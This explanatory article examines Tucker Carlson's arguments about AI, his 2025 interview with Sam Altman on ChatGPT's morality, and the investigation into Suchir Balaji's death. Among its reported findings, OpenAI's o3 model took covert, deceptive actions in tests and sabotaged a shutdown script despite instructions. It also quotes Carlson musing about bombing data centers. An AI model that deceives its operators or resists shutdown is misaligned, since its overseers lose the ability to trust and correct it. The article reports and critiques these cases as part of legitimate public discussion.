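# Tucker Carlson's warnings about AI and his 2025 interview with Sam Altman

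## Who is Tucker Carlson, and what does he say is wrong with AI?

Tucker Carlson is one of the most widely heard political commentators on the American right. He spent fourteen years at Fox News, where his evening show drew about 3.03 million viewers a night in its last full year, according to *Tucker on X* (Jennings, 2023), a student opinion column citing Fortune. Fox let him go in April 2023. That December he announced his own streaming service, the Tucker Carlson Network, according to *Tucker Carlson*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an advocacy group sharply critical of him. He now publishes long interviews online, and by the summer of 2026 he was also planning a new political party, as he told Columbia Journalism Review in *‘All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard’* (2026). He has argued about artificial intelligence since at least 2018, and in September 2025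 he interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train the model further, rewarding the replies that raters prefer, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. Because nobody writes the answers by hand, developers have to work at alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Hallucinations are a natural by-product of predicting text, since a very likely sentence can still be wrong. The models are trained and run in data centers, the sites that house the computers.

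Carlson said in October 2025 that machine learning takes in all the information people have created, and "out of that comes the right answer." The systems actually produce a probable answer. This difference matters for several of his arguments, because some of what he finds uncanny in these systems has a more ordinary explanation in how they work.

### Work and purpose

His oldest complaint is about jobs. In 2018 Carlson told the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro that he favored a blanket ban on self-driving trucks. Driving was the most common job for American men with only a high-school education, he said, and eliminating it would do more social harm than the country could bear. *AI propaganda strikes again*, by Luke Savage, reprints the exchange.

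By 2026 he had widened this into a claim about human nature. In a monologue before his debate with the investor Kevin O'Leary on the May 14 episode of The Tucker Carlson Show, *Tucker vs Kevin O’Leary on the Dystopian AI Future* (2026), Carlson argued that people live to create. He argued that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, therefore cannot replace what people lose to machines.

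The evidence that machines are taking jobs is mixed. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Those affected were programmers and customer-service staff, not truckers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. But these studies cover the chatbots of 2025 and earlier. AI agents can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the reassuring findings are a poor guide to the next few years, and Carlson's worry looks better founded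 than it did when he first raised it.

His point about basic income is harder to test, because no trial has put people in a world without jobs. One large American trial, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure, but they could still find work if they wanted it. A closer parallel is Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile mill around 1930. Sociologists who studied it found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books than before, despite their free time, and that the men walked more slowly. That is roughly what Carlson would predict, but the village was also desperately poor, and poverty alone might account for much of the listlessness.

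Still, "people live to create" does not quite describe what people would lose if AI took their jobs. Most paid work is not very creative, and a person with an income and free time can build a boat or raise children without an employer. Long-haul driving, the job Carlson set out to protect, gave men wages and standing. Losing either would be a real harm, and a government check may well fail to restore the standing.

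### Loss of control

Carlson brought fears about AI itself to a large audience in April 2023, when he interviewed Elon Musk in one of his last interviews at Fox. Musk had called for a halt to AI development a few weeks earlier and now announced a rival to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press report *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (Fortune, 2023).

A year later, Carlson went much further than Musk. In April 2024 he spent more than three hours on Joe Rogan's podcast, where Rogan told him that humanity is a caterpillar spinning a cocoon from which digital life will emerge. Carlson replied that AI would probably "get away from us" and control the people who made it. All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns* quotes him as continuing, "If it's bad for people, we should strangle it in its crib, right now." Then he asked, "why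 not just blow up the data centers?" If AI was going to become the threat Rogan had just described, he said, people had "a moral obligation to murder it immediately." At another point he suggested that hitting data centers might be "a good use of nuclear weapons." Rogan laughed, and Carlson answered, "No, I'm serious. Why is that crazy?", according to Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin’s Theory of Evolution*.

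Headlines about bombing data centers tend to omit Carlson's condition. He was describing what would follow if Rogan's prophecy were true, and he closed by asking why anyone would sit back "if we really believe it will extinguish the human race." He was not telling listeners to attack anything. Still, he leaned toward accepting the condition, since he had just said that AI would likely escape control, and he declined the chance to treat the nuclear remark as a joke.

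The reasoning is partly sound, since anyone who truly expects a technology to kill everyone has grounds to stop it. But a government could do that without bombs, by cutting the power or forbidding construction. A nuclear strike would also kill the people living nearby, which violates Carlson's own standard that whatever is bad for people has to go. Carlson could have raised this objection himself. Biles (2024), in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*, reports that in the same conversation he likened AI to the atomic bomb, as a godlike power that it is immoral to unleash on civilians.

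In 2024, Carlson said of destroying AI that "since it's not alive we don't need to feel bad about that."

Thirteen months later, Carlson was less sure. On May 20, 2025, he released an episode with Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL who hosts a popular podcast. According to the sports and entertainment site Sportskeeda, Carlson said that AI was already beyond human control and that "it's lying to the people who created it, which suggests consciousness." He attributed this to conversations with people involved in the work. Ryan disagreed, answering that humans build the systems and feed them information, which the systems just process. Carlson then recalled asking "one of the biggest forces behind AI," whom he did not name, why people could not simply turn it off. Carlson said the person replied that nobody can be sure the machine is telling the truth about where its power comes from. In May 2026,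 Carlson again argued that AI's lying suggests it is conscious.

The factual premise is largely right. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had taken covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in 13 percent of test runs. Special training reduced the rate to 0.4 percent. Hallucination cannot explain the cases in which the model's written reasoning contains the true answer but its reply to the user contains a false one.

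Deceptive behavior doesn't show that a machine is conscious, though, because evolution and training can produce it wherever it is an advantage. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes of another species to lure its males and eat them. A plover drags a healthy wing along the ground to draw a fox away from its nest. The plover might have some inner life, and perhaps even the firefly does, but few people would say the same of the orchids that deceive male wasps by imitating the look and scent of a female. Pluribus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2019, bluffed because bluffing had helped it win in training.

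To lie in the full human sense, a speaker must believe one thing and intend the listener to believe another. If a model did this, researchers would learn something about the information it holds and the goals it pursues, but not about whether it feels like anything to be the model, which is what philosophers usually mean by consciousness. That question remains open, and Carlson's conclusion may turn out to be right, but lying is poor evidence for it.

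Carlson's warning also does not depend on AI having experiences. A system that deceives its operators and resists correction is dangerous either way, and the case for worrying about control is stronger without that claim. "Already beyond human control" was an overstatement in May 2025, when companies were routinely retraining and retiring their models. The story about electricity is hearsay, and an odd story, since an operator can learn where a data center gets its power from the meters and the utility without asking the software. A better example of Carlson's concern came that same month, when Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. That was a laboratory test, and the researchers could still stop the model.

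Carlson justified destroying AI without remorse on the grounds that it is lifeless. If lying does suggest consciousness, that argument has a problem he has not addressed. By September 2025 he was asking Altman directly whether ChatGPT is alive, and Altman said no, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*.

### Worship and the occult

Carlson's religious objection to AI was modest at first. On Rogan's show he predicted that "people will worship AI as a god," but he disagreed when Rogan said that AI would at some point essentially become one. Carlson said a machine might surpass the human brain but would still be something people had made. This is the traditional warning against idols, which holds that the idol has no power and that the harm comes from worshipping it.

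The forecast has held up reasonably well. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, had founded a church devoted to AI as early as 2017. Rogan later speculated that Jesus might return as an AI, which dismayed a columnist in The Irish Times (2025). These cases show that some people will treat AI as sacred, but they don't show how many will.

On October 3, 2025, Carlson released an interview with Conrad Flynn, a writer and television producer who had been researching a show about rock music and the occult when acquaintances told him of similar interests in Silicon Valley. The Singju Post published the full transcript, which shows that Flynn, rather than Carlson, made most of the startling claims.

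Flynn brought up Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and champions runaway AI. According to Flynn, Land believes that AI will become all-knowing, destroy humanity and turn out to be the demons of the Book of Revelation, and he favors this outcome. Flynn traced the idea of animating matter with symbols to Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, and to the golem, a clay servant of Prague legend that runs amok. He also compared universal online identity checks to the mark of the beast, without which, in Revelation, nobody can buy or sell. When Flynn cited Musk, who once said that AI developers were "summoning the demon," Carlson corrected him, saying that Musk had been trying to warn people, while Land wanted it to happen.

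Much of what Carlson said took the form of questions. He asked whether the people who finance and build AI believe it to be a spiritual entity, and when Flynn began to speculate about what AI is, Carlson steered him back to what its makers think. Carlson's most quoted image, "a husk into which an independent spirit moves," summarized what Flynn was describing. But Carlson also made many claims of his own. He said that a spiritual realm exists and acts on people all the time, that nuclear weapons are demonic, and that the technology barons turn out to be "really religious," in the sense of "a dark religion." At the end he told Flynn that everyone senses powerful people are using the occult to gain power, and added, "You're confirming that it is in fact happening."

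Flynn had confirmed very little. His evidence that AI's builders hold such beliefs consisted mainly of conversations with unnamed venture capitalists, plus an engineer friend's claim that some AI output defies normal mathematics. Researchers cannot yet explain much of the very complicated calculation inside a large model, but that gap in knowledge is not evidence of an outside being. Land does have readers in the industry, but someone inspired by him could still build a language model entirely from arithmetic.

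As part of his evidence, Flynn quoted the mathematician Alan Turing, by way of the writer George Gilder, as saying that computers depend on outside "oracles" and that an oracle "cannot be a machine." The words are genuine and come from Turing's work of the late 1930s. Turing was imagining a device that answers questions no computer could answer, to study how unsolvable problems relate to one another. The oracle cannot be a machine because he defined it that way. ChatGPT runs on ordinary computers and contains no oracle.

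A larger problem is that Flynn's theory fits any outcome. Flynn said that if AI is part of the Antichrist's system, it would go "incredibly well" for a time, with peace and rising living standards, before the catastrophe. Carlson agreed that the story would end badly, as he thinks it does with drugs. Yet earlier in the same conversation, Carlson said he became religious through the insight that "a tree can only be judged by its fruits." This is nearly the same rule he gave Rogan, to stop AI if it is bad for people, and it is the most consistent part of what he has said about AI. Evidence can show whether AI passes that test, but a believer who treats good results as a sign of evil is no longer applying it.

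Carlson's spiritual vocabulary is recent, by his own account. He said that he first heard an interviewee call something "demonic" no more than six years earlier, that it shocked him, and that he would now approach every story he had ever covered differently. His argument about truck drivers predates that change.

### Surveillance and propaganda

In his May 14, 2026 monologue, Carlson said the more immediate danger is that AI gives governments powers of surveillance and propaganda that would end privacy. He suggested that talk of AI acting on its own may serve to hide this danger. He has since made the same complaint about Donald Trump, whom he once supported. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, quotes him faulting Trump for "encouraging more surveillance, more spying on Americans," and for promoting data centers that would aid it.

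This argument needs the fewest assumptions of his four. Phones, cameras and card payments already record most of what people do, and in June 2023 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a report acknowledging that American agencies buy sensitive data about Americans on the open market. The labor of reading the files protected most people, because no government could afford enough readers. A language model can read all of the files and summarize each one for very little money.

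The propaganda half of Carlson's warning has experimental support. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots shifted political opinions, and that the techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the study measured changes in survey answers, which is far from showing that chatbots can control a population.

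"End" is too strong for privacy as well, at least in countries where courts can still block government surveillance. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from the carrier, and a legislature could extend the same protection to data that agencies now buy. Most data centers serve commercial customers. Governments can use that capacity to spy, but the existence of a data center does not show that anyone built it for spying.

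Carlson's suggestion that fear of autonomous AI may be a distraction from surveillance is the weakest part of his argument. He offered it as a suspicion about motive, and a government that hands its surveillance to a system it cannot fully control faces both dangers. The suggestion also fits poorly with his own record. He had spent three years presenting the fear of autonomous AI to one of its largest audiences, and in the same month that he called it a possible distraction, he was still telling listeners that AI lies to its makers.

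## What did Sam Altman tell Carlson about the morality built into ChatGPT?

Carlson published the interview on September 10, 2025, under the title "Sam Altman on God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death of His Former Employee." It lasts 56 minutes, according to Pirate Wires (2025), a technology and politics publication. About five minutes concern the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. Much of the rest is an argument over who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong.

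### Is ChatGPT alive?

Carlson began by asking whether ChatGPT is alive, since it seems to reason and produces results that nobody programmed in. Altman said no, because such systems "don't do anything unless you ask" and have no sense of agency. This was already a little out of date, because two months earlier OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out many-step tasks once a user has set them. Two days after the interview, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules telling agents to stay within the scope a user has agreed to and to prefer actions that people can reverse. Waiting to be asked is also poor evidence that something isn't alive, since a dormant seed is alive and waits too.

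Carlson then said that someone deeply involved in the technology had told him the systems lie. Altman replied by explaining hallucination, using the example of a user who asks what year President Tucker Carlson was born. The right answer is that Carlson was never president, but early versions of ChatGPT would give a year. People who ask when a president was born usually have the right name, so a year was the most probable continuation. Altman said OpenAI had mostly trained this out and would eventually solve it fully. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI had argued that same month that training for high test scores also encourages bluffing, because most tests give a model credit for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know." OpenAI was still revising its guidance on false premises in August 2026.

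When ChatGPT makes up a date, it is making the same kind of guess as a phone that suggests "birthday" after "happy," but to Carlson this seemed like "an act of will," with a "spark of life to it." Altman said ChatGPT was a big computer multiplying large numbers, though he conceded that using it feels like more than using a fancy calculator. He sensed nothing divine in it.

Altman's answer about hallucinations did not fully address Carlson's question about lying, because a hallucination is a mistake. Later that month, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported finding covert actions in o3 that come much closer to what Carlson's informant described.

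### Whose morality does it follow?

Carlson asked what moral framework people have put into ChatGPT if it is just a machine. Altman said that the base model, the product of the first stage of training, draws on all of humanity, good and bad. OpenAI then aligns it using the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave, including what they should refuse. Altman said that publishing the rules lets people tell whether a behavior they dislike is a bug or intended.

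Carlson answered that the world's literature contradicts itself. He said the Marquis de Sade, a French novelist who wrote about sexual cruelty, has nothing in common with the Gospel of John, and asked why one is better than the other. Altman said this was why OpenAI wrote the Spec. When Carlson pressed him for the criteria behind it, Altman said the company had consulted "like, hundreds of moral philosophers" and then made some decisions.

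That describes a procedure rather than the standard Carlson had asked for. Altman gave a standard a moment later, when he said he likes to "treat our adult users like adults" unless society has a strong interest in stopping them. For example, ChatGPT should not help build a bioweapon, even if the person asking is a biologist who is only curious. This is a liberal morality close to John Stuart Mill's. Altman could have used it to answer the question about Sade, whose heroes torture people who have not consented, but he never made the connection.

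Carlson also asked for names, but Altman would not identify the employees on OpenAI's model behavior team. He said that "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me," because he or the board can overrule the team. Some of the names were already public. Joanne Jang and Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behavior, had discussed the Spec with The Verge in February 2025. TechYes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reproduces the article.

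Carlson objected that Altman's upbringing would then shape the morals of billions. He argued that until about 1945 every moral code appealed to a higher power, and asked where Altman got his. Altman named his family, community, school and religion. Carlson's history is wrong, since Aristotle based his ethics on human flourishing and Jeremy Bentham on pleasure and pain, but the worry about one man's influence doesn't depend on it. Altman said that ChatGPT already allows things he personally disagrees with, and that it should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view."

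Averaging works for quantities such as height, but not for moral views. If 60 percent of people think assisted dying is permissible and 40 percent think it is murder, the average is that it is 60 percent permissible, which nobody believes and which doesn't help a chatbot decide what to tell a dying patient.

A vote may not settle the matter either. Three equal groups of users might vote on whether ChatGPT should respond to the patient by arguing against assisted dying, describing the law neutrally, or declining to discuss it.

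| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Argue against | Describe neutrally | Decline |
| Group B | Describe neutrally | Decline | Argue against |
| Group C | Decline | Argue against | Describe neutrally |

Two-thirds of users prefer arguing against over neutrality, two-thirds prefer neutrality over declining, and two-thirds prefer declining over arguing against. So whatever ChatGPT does, a majority would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

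Altman did not say how he would weight the average, and he named two different populations, OpenAI's users for now and humanity eventually. Carlson quickly challenged the idea by asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that users should be free to hold that view and that the AI should not call them "wrong or immoral or dumb." This policy of toleration is more workable than averaging, and it differs from averaging because it lets each user keep a view instead of blending all views into one.

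Some of OpenAI's limits cannot come from averaging people's moral views. In the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) sets "root" rules that no user or outside developer can override, including a ban on detailed help with biological weapons. OpenAI also instructs the model to take no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI is right not to build a model that faithfully reflects the average view, because most societies accepted slavery for much of recorded history and such a model would have accepted it too.

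The closest thing to averaging in the Spec is an instruction to give each significant view space in an answer in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI also reported in August 2025 that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected others, so the company kept the final decision.

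### Assisted dying and the suicide estimate

Carlson then brought up a lawsuit against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped their son take his own life. Carlson asked whether ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. "Well, yes, of course," Altman said.

Carlson pointed out that Canada and Switzerland permit assisted suicide. Altman first said it would be reasonable to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and OpenAI cannot reach the parents. When Carlson returned to adults, Altman said that OpenAI respects different societies' laws, and that he could imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill patient what the law allows, along with reasons not to choose assisted suicide. Carlson concluded that ChatGPT is not always against suicide. Altman agreed, but warned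 that he was "thinking on the spot" and might change his mind. He added that ChatGPT should not advocate suicide, and that perhaps it should not be "for or against things" at all.

The published transcripts attribute some lines in this passage to the wrong speaker. The Singju Post attributes "That's not crazy" to Altman, but Carlson said it as part of a question suggesting that Altman would accept ChatGPT giving suicidal people dangerous information without judgment. Altman's actual reply was "That's not what I'm saying." Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview* gets that exchange right but attributes Altman's remark about respecting different laws to Carlson.

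Later Carlson told Altman that he had "already said it's okay for the machine to steer people toward suicide" if they are terminally ill. Altman had actually said that ChatGPT should not advocate suicide. Altman asked what Carlson would have ChatGPT tell a Canadian dying of cancer who wants to know the options. Carlson answered, "If we're against killing, then we're against killing." Altman called that a coherent position and said he would like more than a couple of minutes to think about it.

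Carlson's view is coherent as a position on what governments should do, but he did not explain why a chatbot should conceal a country's law from a patient who asks. He also said that countries with legal assisted suicide are killing people "by the thousands" for destitution, poor housing and depression. Canadian law requires a serious and incurable medical condition, and in 2023 Health Canada counted 15,343 assisted deaths, about 96 percent of them among people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. Some disabled Canadians have said that poverty or bad housing drove them to apply, but the official figures do not show thousands of such cases.

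Altman looked unprepared in the exchange, surprisingly for someone who had just accepted responsibility for these decisions. But he was right that mentioning a legal option differs from recommending it, and right to distinguish between a depressed teenager and a dying 85-year-old.

When Carlson asked what kept him awake, Altman estimated that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves. He based this on about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and about 10 percent of the world talking to ChatGPT. Both figures are reasonable. The World Health Organization estimated 727,000 suicides in 2021, or about 14,000 a week, and the 700 million weekly users that Pirate Wires reports are between 8 and 9 percent of the world's population.

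Multiplying the two assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. They might not, because the service is not open to young children, who rarely kill themselves, and people in distress may be especially likely to use it. Altman's next remark, that these people "probably talked about it," does not follow from the arithmetic, which includes users who never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. The figure is also not an estimate of deaths that ChatGPT caused. That October, OpenAI published a more informative figure, reporting that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

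OpenAI soon adopted the policy on teenagers that Altman had suggested. On September 16, six days after the interview, he announced that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Parental controls followed that month. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under them, ChatGPT should refuse to help teenagers hide harmful behavior and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In August 2026, OpenAI revised its guidance on how its models should relate to teenagers.

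### A religion without a catechism

Near the end of the interview, Carlson said that people treat AI as more powerful than themselves and look to it for guidance, so "it's a religion." Religions, he said, have a catechism that publicly states what they are for and against. He said ChatGPT also stands for something, though he did not know what, and that unless its makers admit this, it "guides us in a kind of stealthy way" toward conclusions we may not notice we are reaching. He asked why they don't simply announce that ChatGPT is for suicide for the terminally ill but not for kids. Altman replied that the Model Spec exists for this purpose and that he expects it to become very long and complicated.

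Carlson's definition of religion is too loose. Drivers rely on navigation apps that have more information about the roads than any person, and nobody calls that worship. Religions also don't always publish their teachings. Ancient Athens could put people to death for revealing the mysteries of Eleusis. But Carlson's demand for openness would be just as reasonable if AI were nothing like a religion. In the interview he asked only that OpenAI disclose ChatGPT's catechism, though Pirate Wires suggests he wanted it to be basically the Bible.

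OpenAI had largely done so. It published the first Spec in May 2024, and the February 2025 version ran to 63 pages. Anyone can read in it that the model should criticize OpenAI on request, argue for either side of a political question, and give a straight answer where there is no real moral dispute. Carlson could have challenged Altman on particular lines, which would have made for a better interview.

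Carlson would not have found a list of positions on contested moral questions in OpenAI's Model Spec, because the company usually instructs the model to take none. The Spec acknowledges that this may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." But Carlson was right to press the point, because the company cannot avoid that role entirely. To someone who believes assisted dying is murder, a list of considerations on both sides is already a moral judgment.

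According to the same account, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result. The account mentions researchers, engineers, lawyers, communications staff and public feedback, but not the hundreds of moral philosophers Altman cited. Without a list of them, outsiders cannot check whom OpenAI consulted or what advice it rejected.

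OpenAI also says that the public Spec may not include every detail, and that it has non-public policies, some of which would reveal dangerous information if published. Under the Spec, models should decline to confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. If a user tries to extract an instruction that OpenAI or a developer has explicitly marked confidential, the Spec ranks even an outright lie as better than revealing it. OpenAI says such cases will almost never arise in normal use, and it promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Still, the Spec sometimes permits ChatGPT to lie about unpublished rules, which is close to what Carlson was worried about.

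*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a sharper version of his complaint. It argues that unless OpenAI commits to keeping the public Spec complete, the company could start using a secret one without breaking any promise. The post also asks for the rules governing models that OpenAI uses only internally, which might do its research or lobbying. OpenAI acknowledges that even its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

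OpenAI could not disclose everything in a rulebook, though. Altman said he loses the most sleep over very small choices about how the model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it. He had noticed people picking up its rhythm and frequent em dashes, an effect OpenAI never intended. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development had already found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve," were becoming more common in speech. If a chatbot can change how people talk without anyone planning it, it might also change what they think is right, and its makers could not warn them in advance.

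### War, power, privacy and work

Carlson asked whether Altman would let governments use his technology to kill people. Altman said OpenAI would not build "killer attack drones," but he suspected that many people in the military ask ChatGPT for advice, and he did not know exactly how to feel about that. He made it sound like something soldiers did on their own. But the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million that June for prototypes whose uses included warfighting, and the company had been working with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones since December 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those are real limits, but they allow the military to use OpenAI's models in decisions to kill,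 which is what Carlson had asked about.

Altman was more relaxed about power. He said he used to worry that AI would concentrate it in a few people or companies, but now expected billions of users to become more capable together. Both can happen at once, as when the telephone helped nearly everyone in America while one company, AT&T, controlled most of the network. Altman had some reason to see this, since minutes later he told Carlson that he could overrule decisions about how ChatGPT behaves. He also said that Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had given the company no chance of success, left to compete with it, and later sued.

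By the summer of 2026, Altman was willing to consider limits on the technology itself. That July, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter asking for the option to buy time as risks emerge. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* lists Altman among the industry leaders who said they supported pacing AI's capabilities. On August 18, OpenAI published a post on pacing development as models become dangerous in cybersecurity, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company documents.

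When Carlson said that everyone outside the building feared totalitarian control, Altman answered that the policy he most wanted to see passed was what he calls AI privilege. It would shield conversations with an AI from the government, as the law shields conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The comparison slightly overstates existing protections, since American federal courts protect conversations with a psychotherapist but recognize no general privilege for doctors. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, a rival chatbot.

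Altman's proposal is good, because people now tell chatbots things they would once have told only a professional. It would do little about Carlson's larger fear, since a government can run its own AI on phone records and camera footage without asking OpenAI for anything. Altman also told Carlson that, as far as he knew, OpenAI released user information only under subpoena, and he promised to check. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it might report users to the police if they posed an imminent threat of serious harm to others.

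Altman was confident that AI would replace many customer-support workers and that nurses were fairly safe, but he was unsure about programmers. Someone had told him that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years, though he admitted he had no idea whether that was true. He guessed that AI would squeeze much of that change into a short period without greatly raising the long-run total. The figure is at least plausible, since David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But 75 years is longer than a career, so much of that change could happen as older workers retired and younger ones trained for something else. The same change in ten years would hit people mid-career, even if the long-run total stayed the same.

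Carlson's last worry was that AI can imitate people so well that everyone will have to prove their identity with biometrics, such as face or fingerprint scans, which will end privacy. Altman said biometrics should not be mandatory, even for banking or boarding a plane. He suggested that families could agree on code words and presidents could sign urgent messages cryptographically. He was right that proving identity does not require a body scan, since a bank can issue a physical security key. But he didn't mention that he had co-founded World, which scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human, and Carlson didn't ask about it.

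In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent buy things after the user approves the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. Apple keeps the face and fingerprint data for those systems on the user's device, so the feature is much closer to the fingerprint lock Altman said he might like for his Bitcoin than to the universal identity checks Carlson fears.

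## What was said about Suchir Balaji's death, and how was the interview received?

Suchir Balaji grew up in Cupertino, California, studied computer science at Berkeley and spent nearly four years at OpenAI. He helped gather and organize the internet data that went into GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He left in August 2024, and that October he told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law. On November 26, 2024, police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment. He was 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and that is still the official finding.

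### Balaji's complaint

Balaji's argument was about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Balaji's main complaint was about the effect on the market. If ChatGPT learns from a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and then answers those questions itself, fewer people have a reason to visit the website.

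Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, disagreed in the same Times article. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, later told Fortune that Balaji's essay on the subject read like the work of a really smart non-lawyer. But the argument has since found some support in court. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in a suit brought by authors because they had not shown that its AI hurt their sales. He also wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the output could flood the market. William Alsup, a judge on the same court, had rejected that reasoning two days earlier.

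Carlson asked Altman about copyright just before bringing up Balaji. Altman said a model should be able to learn from a work, as a person can, but not plagiarize it. Carlson then asked whether OpenAI had ever taken copyrighted material without paying, and Altman replied that the company trains on publicly available information. That doesn't answer the question, since a newspaper article can be free to read online and still be under copyright. Carlson could have pressed him with Balaji's own argument, but he moved on to Balaji's death.

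Most coverage calls Balaji a whistleblower, though he had not revealed any company secrets and his essay was a legal argument that anyone could have made. On November 18, 2024, lawyers for the Times, which was suing OpenAI, named him in a court filing as one of several people who might have relevant documents. He had also said he would testify against the company.

### What the authorities found

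Balaji's parents last heard from him on November 22. His mother, Poornima Ramarao, knocked on his door three days later and got no answer. The next day she reported him missing and police entered the apartment, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). He had died of a single gunshot wound. Fortune (2024) reported that police told CNBC in December that they had found no evidence of foul play.

The authorities gave few details until February 14, 2025, when they released a four-page letter and a 13-page medical examiner's report. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) describes both. The medical examiner found no evidence of any cause other than suicide. The police said there was "insufficient evidence" to find the death was a homicide. Police Chief Bill Scott and David Serrano Sewell, executive director of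 the medical examiner's office, signed the letter, according to SFist (2025).

The strongest evidence is that nobody else seems to have entered the apartment. The police found its only door deadbolted, and nobody could readily have entered through the windows. Investigators saw no sign of forced entry or disturbance. Security footage and records from the building's electronic key fobs showed nobody else entering during the period when he died, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025).

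Other findings are weaker than they may sound. Balaji's DNA was on the gun, but he owned it, so his DNA would be there in any case. Investigators found gunshot residue on his hands, which can settle on anyone close to a shot. They also found searches about brain anatomy on his computer, but he had been planning a nonprofit that would work on machine learning and neuroscience.

Together, the findings still make murder hard to believe. A killer would have had to get in without force, avoid the cameras and the fob records, use Balaji's own gun and leave the only door locked. Someone with a copied key and help inside the building might have managed it, but no authority has reported any evidence of such a person.

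The police closed the case. According to India Currents, an Indian American magazine, they said they would reopen it only if there were grounds for a criminal charge and the time limit for bringing one had not run out. California has no time limit for prosecuting murder, so the police could still reopen the case if new evidence supported a murder charge.

### The family's case

Ramarao and her husband, Balaji Ramamurthy, believe that somebody killed their son. They hired private investigators and a forensic pathologist, Joseph Cohen, who performed a second autopsy. Cohen called the wound "atypical and uncommon in suicides" and noted a bruise on the back of the head, according to the parents' court complaint, as summarized in KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*. Forensic investigators working for the family also questioned the blood pattern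 in the apartment.

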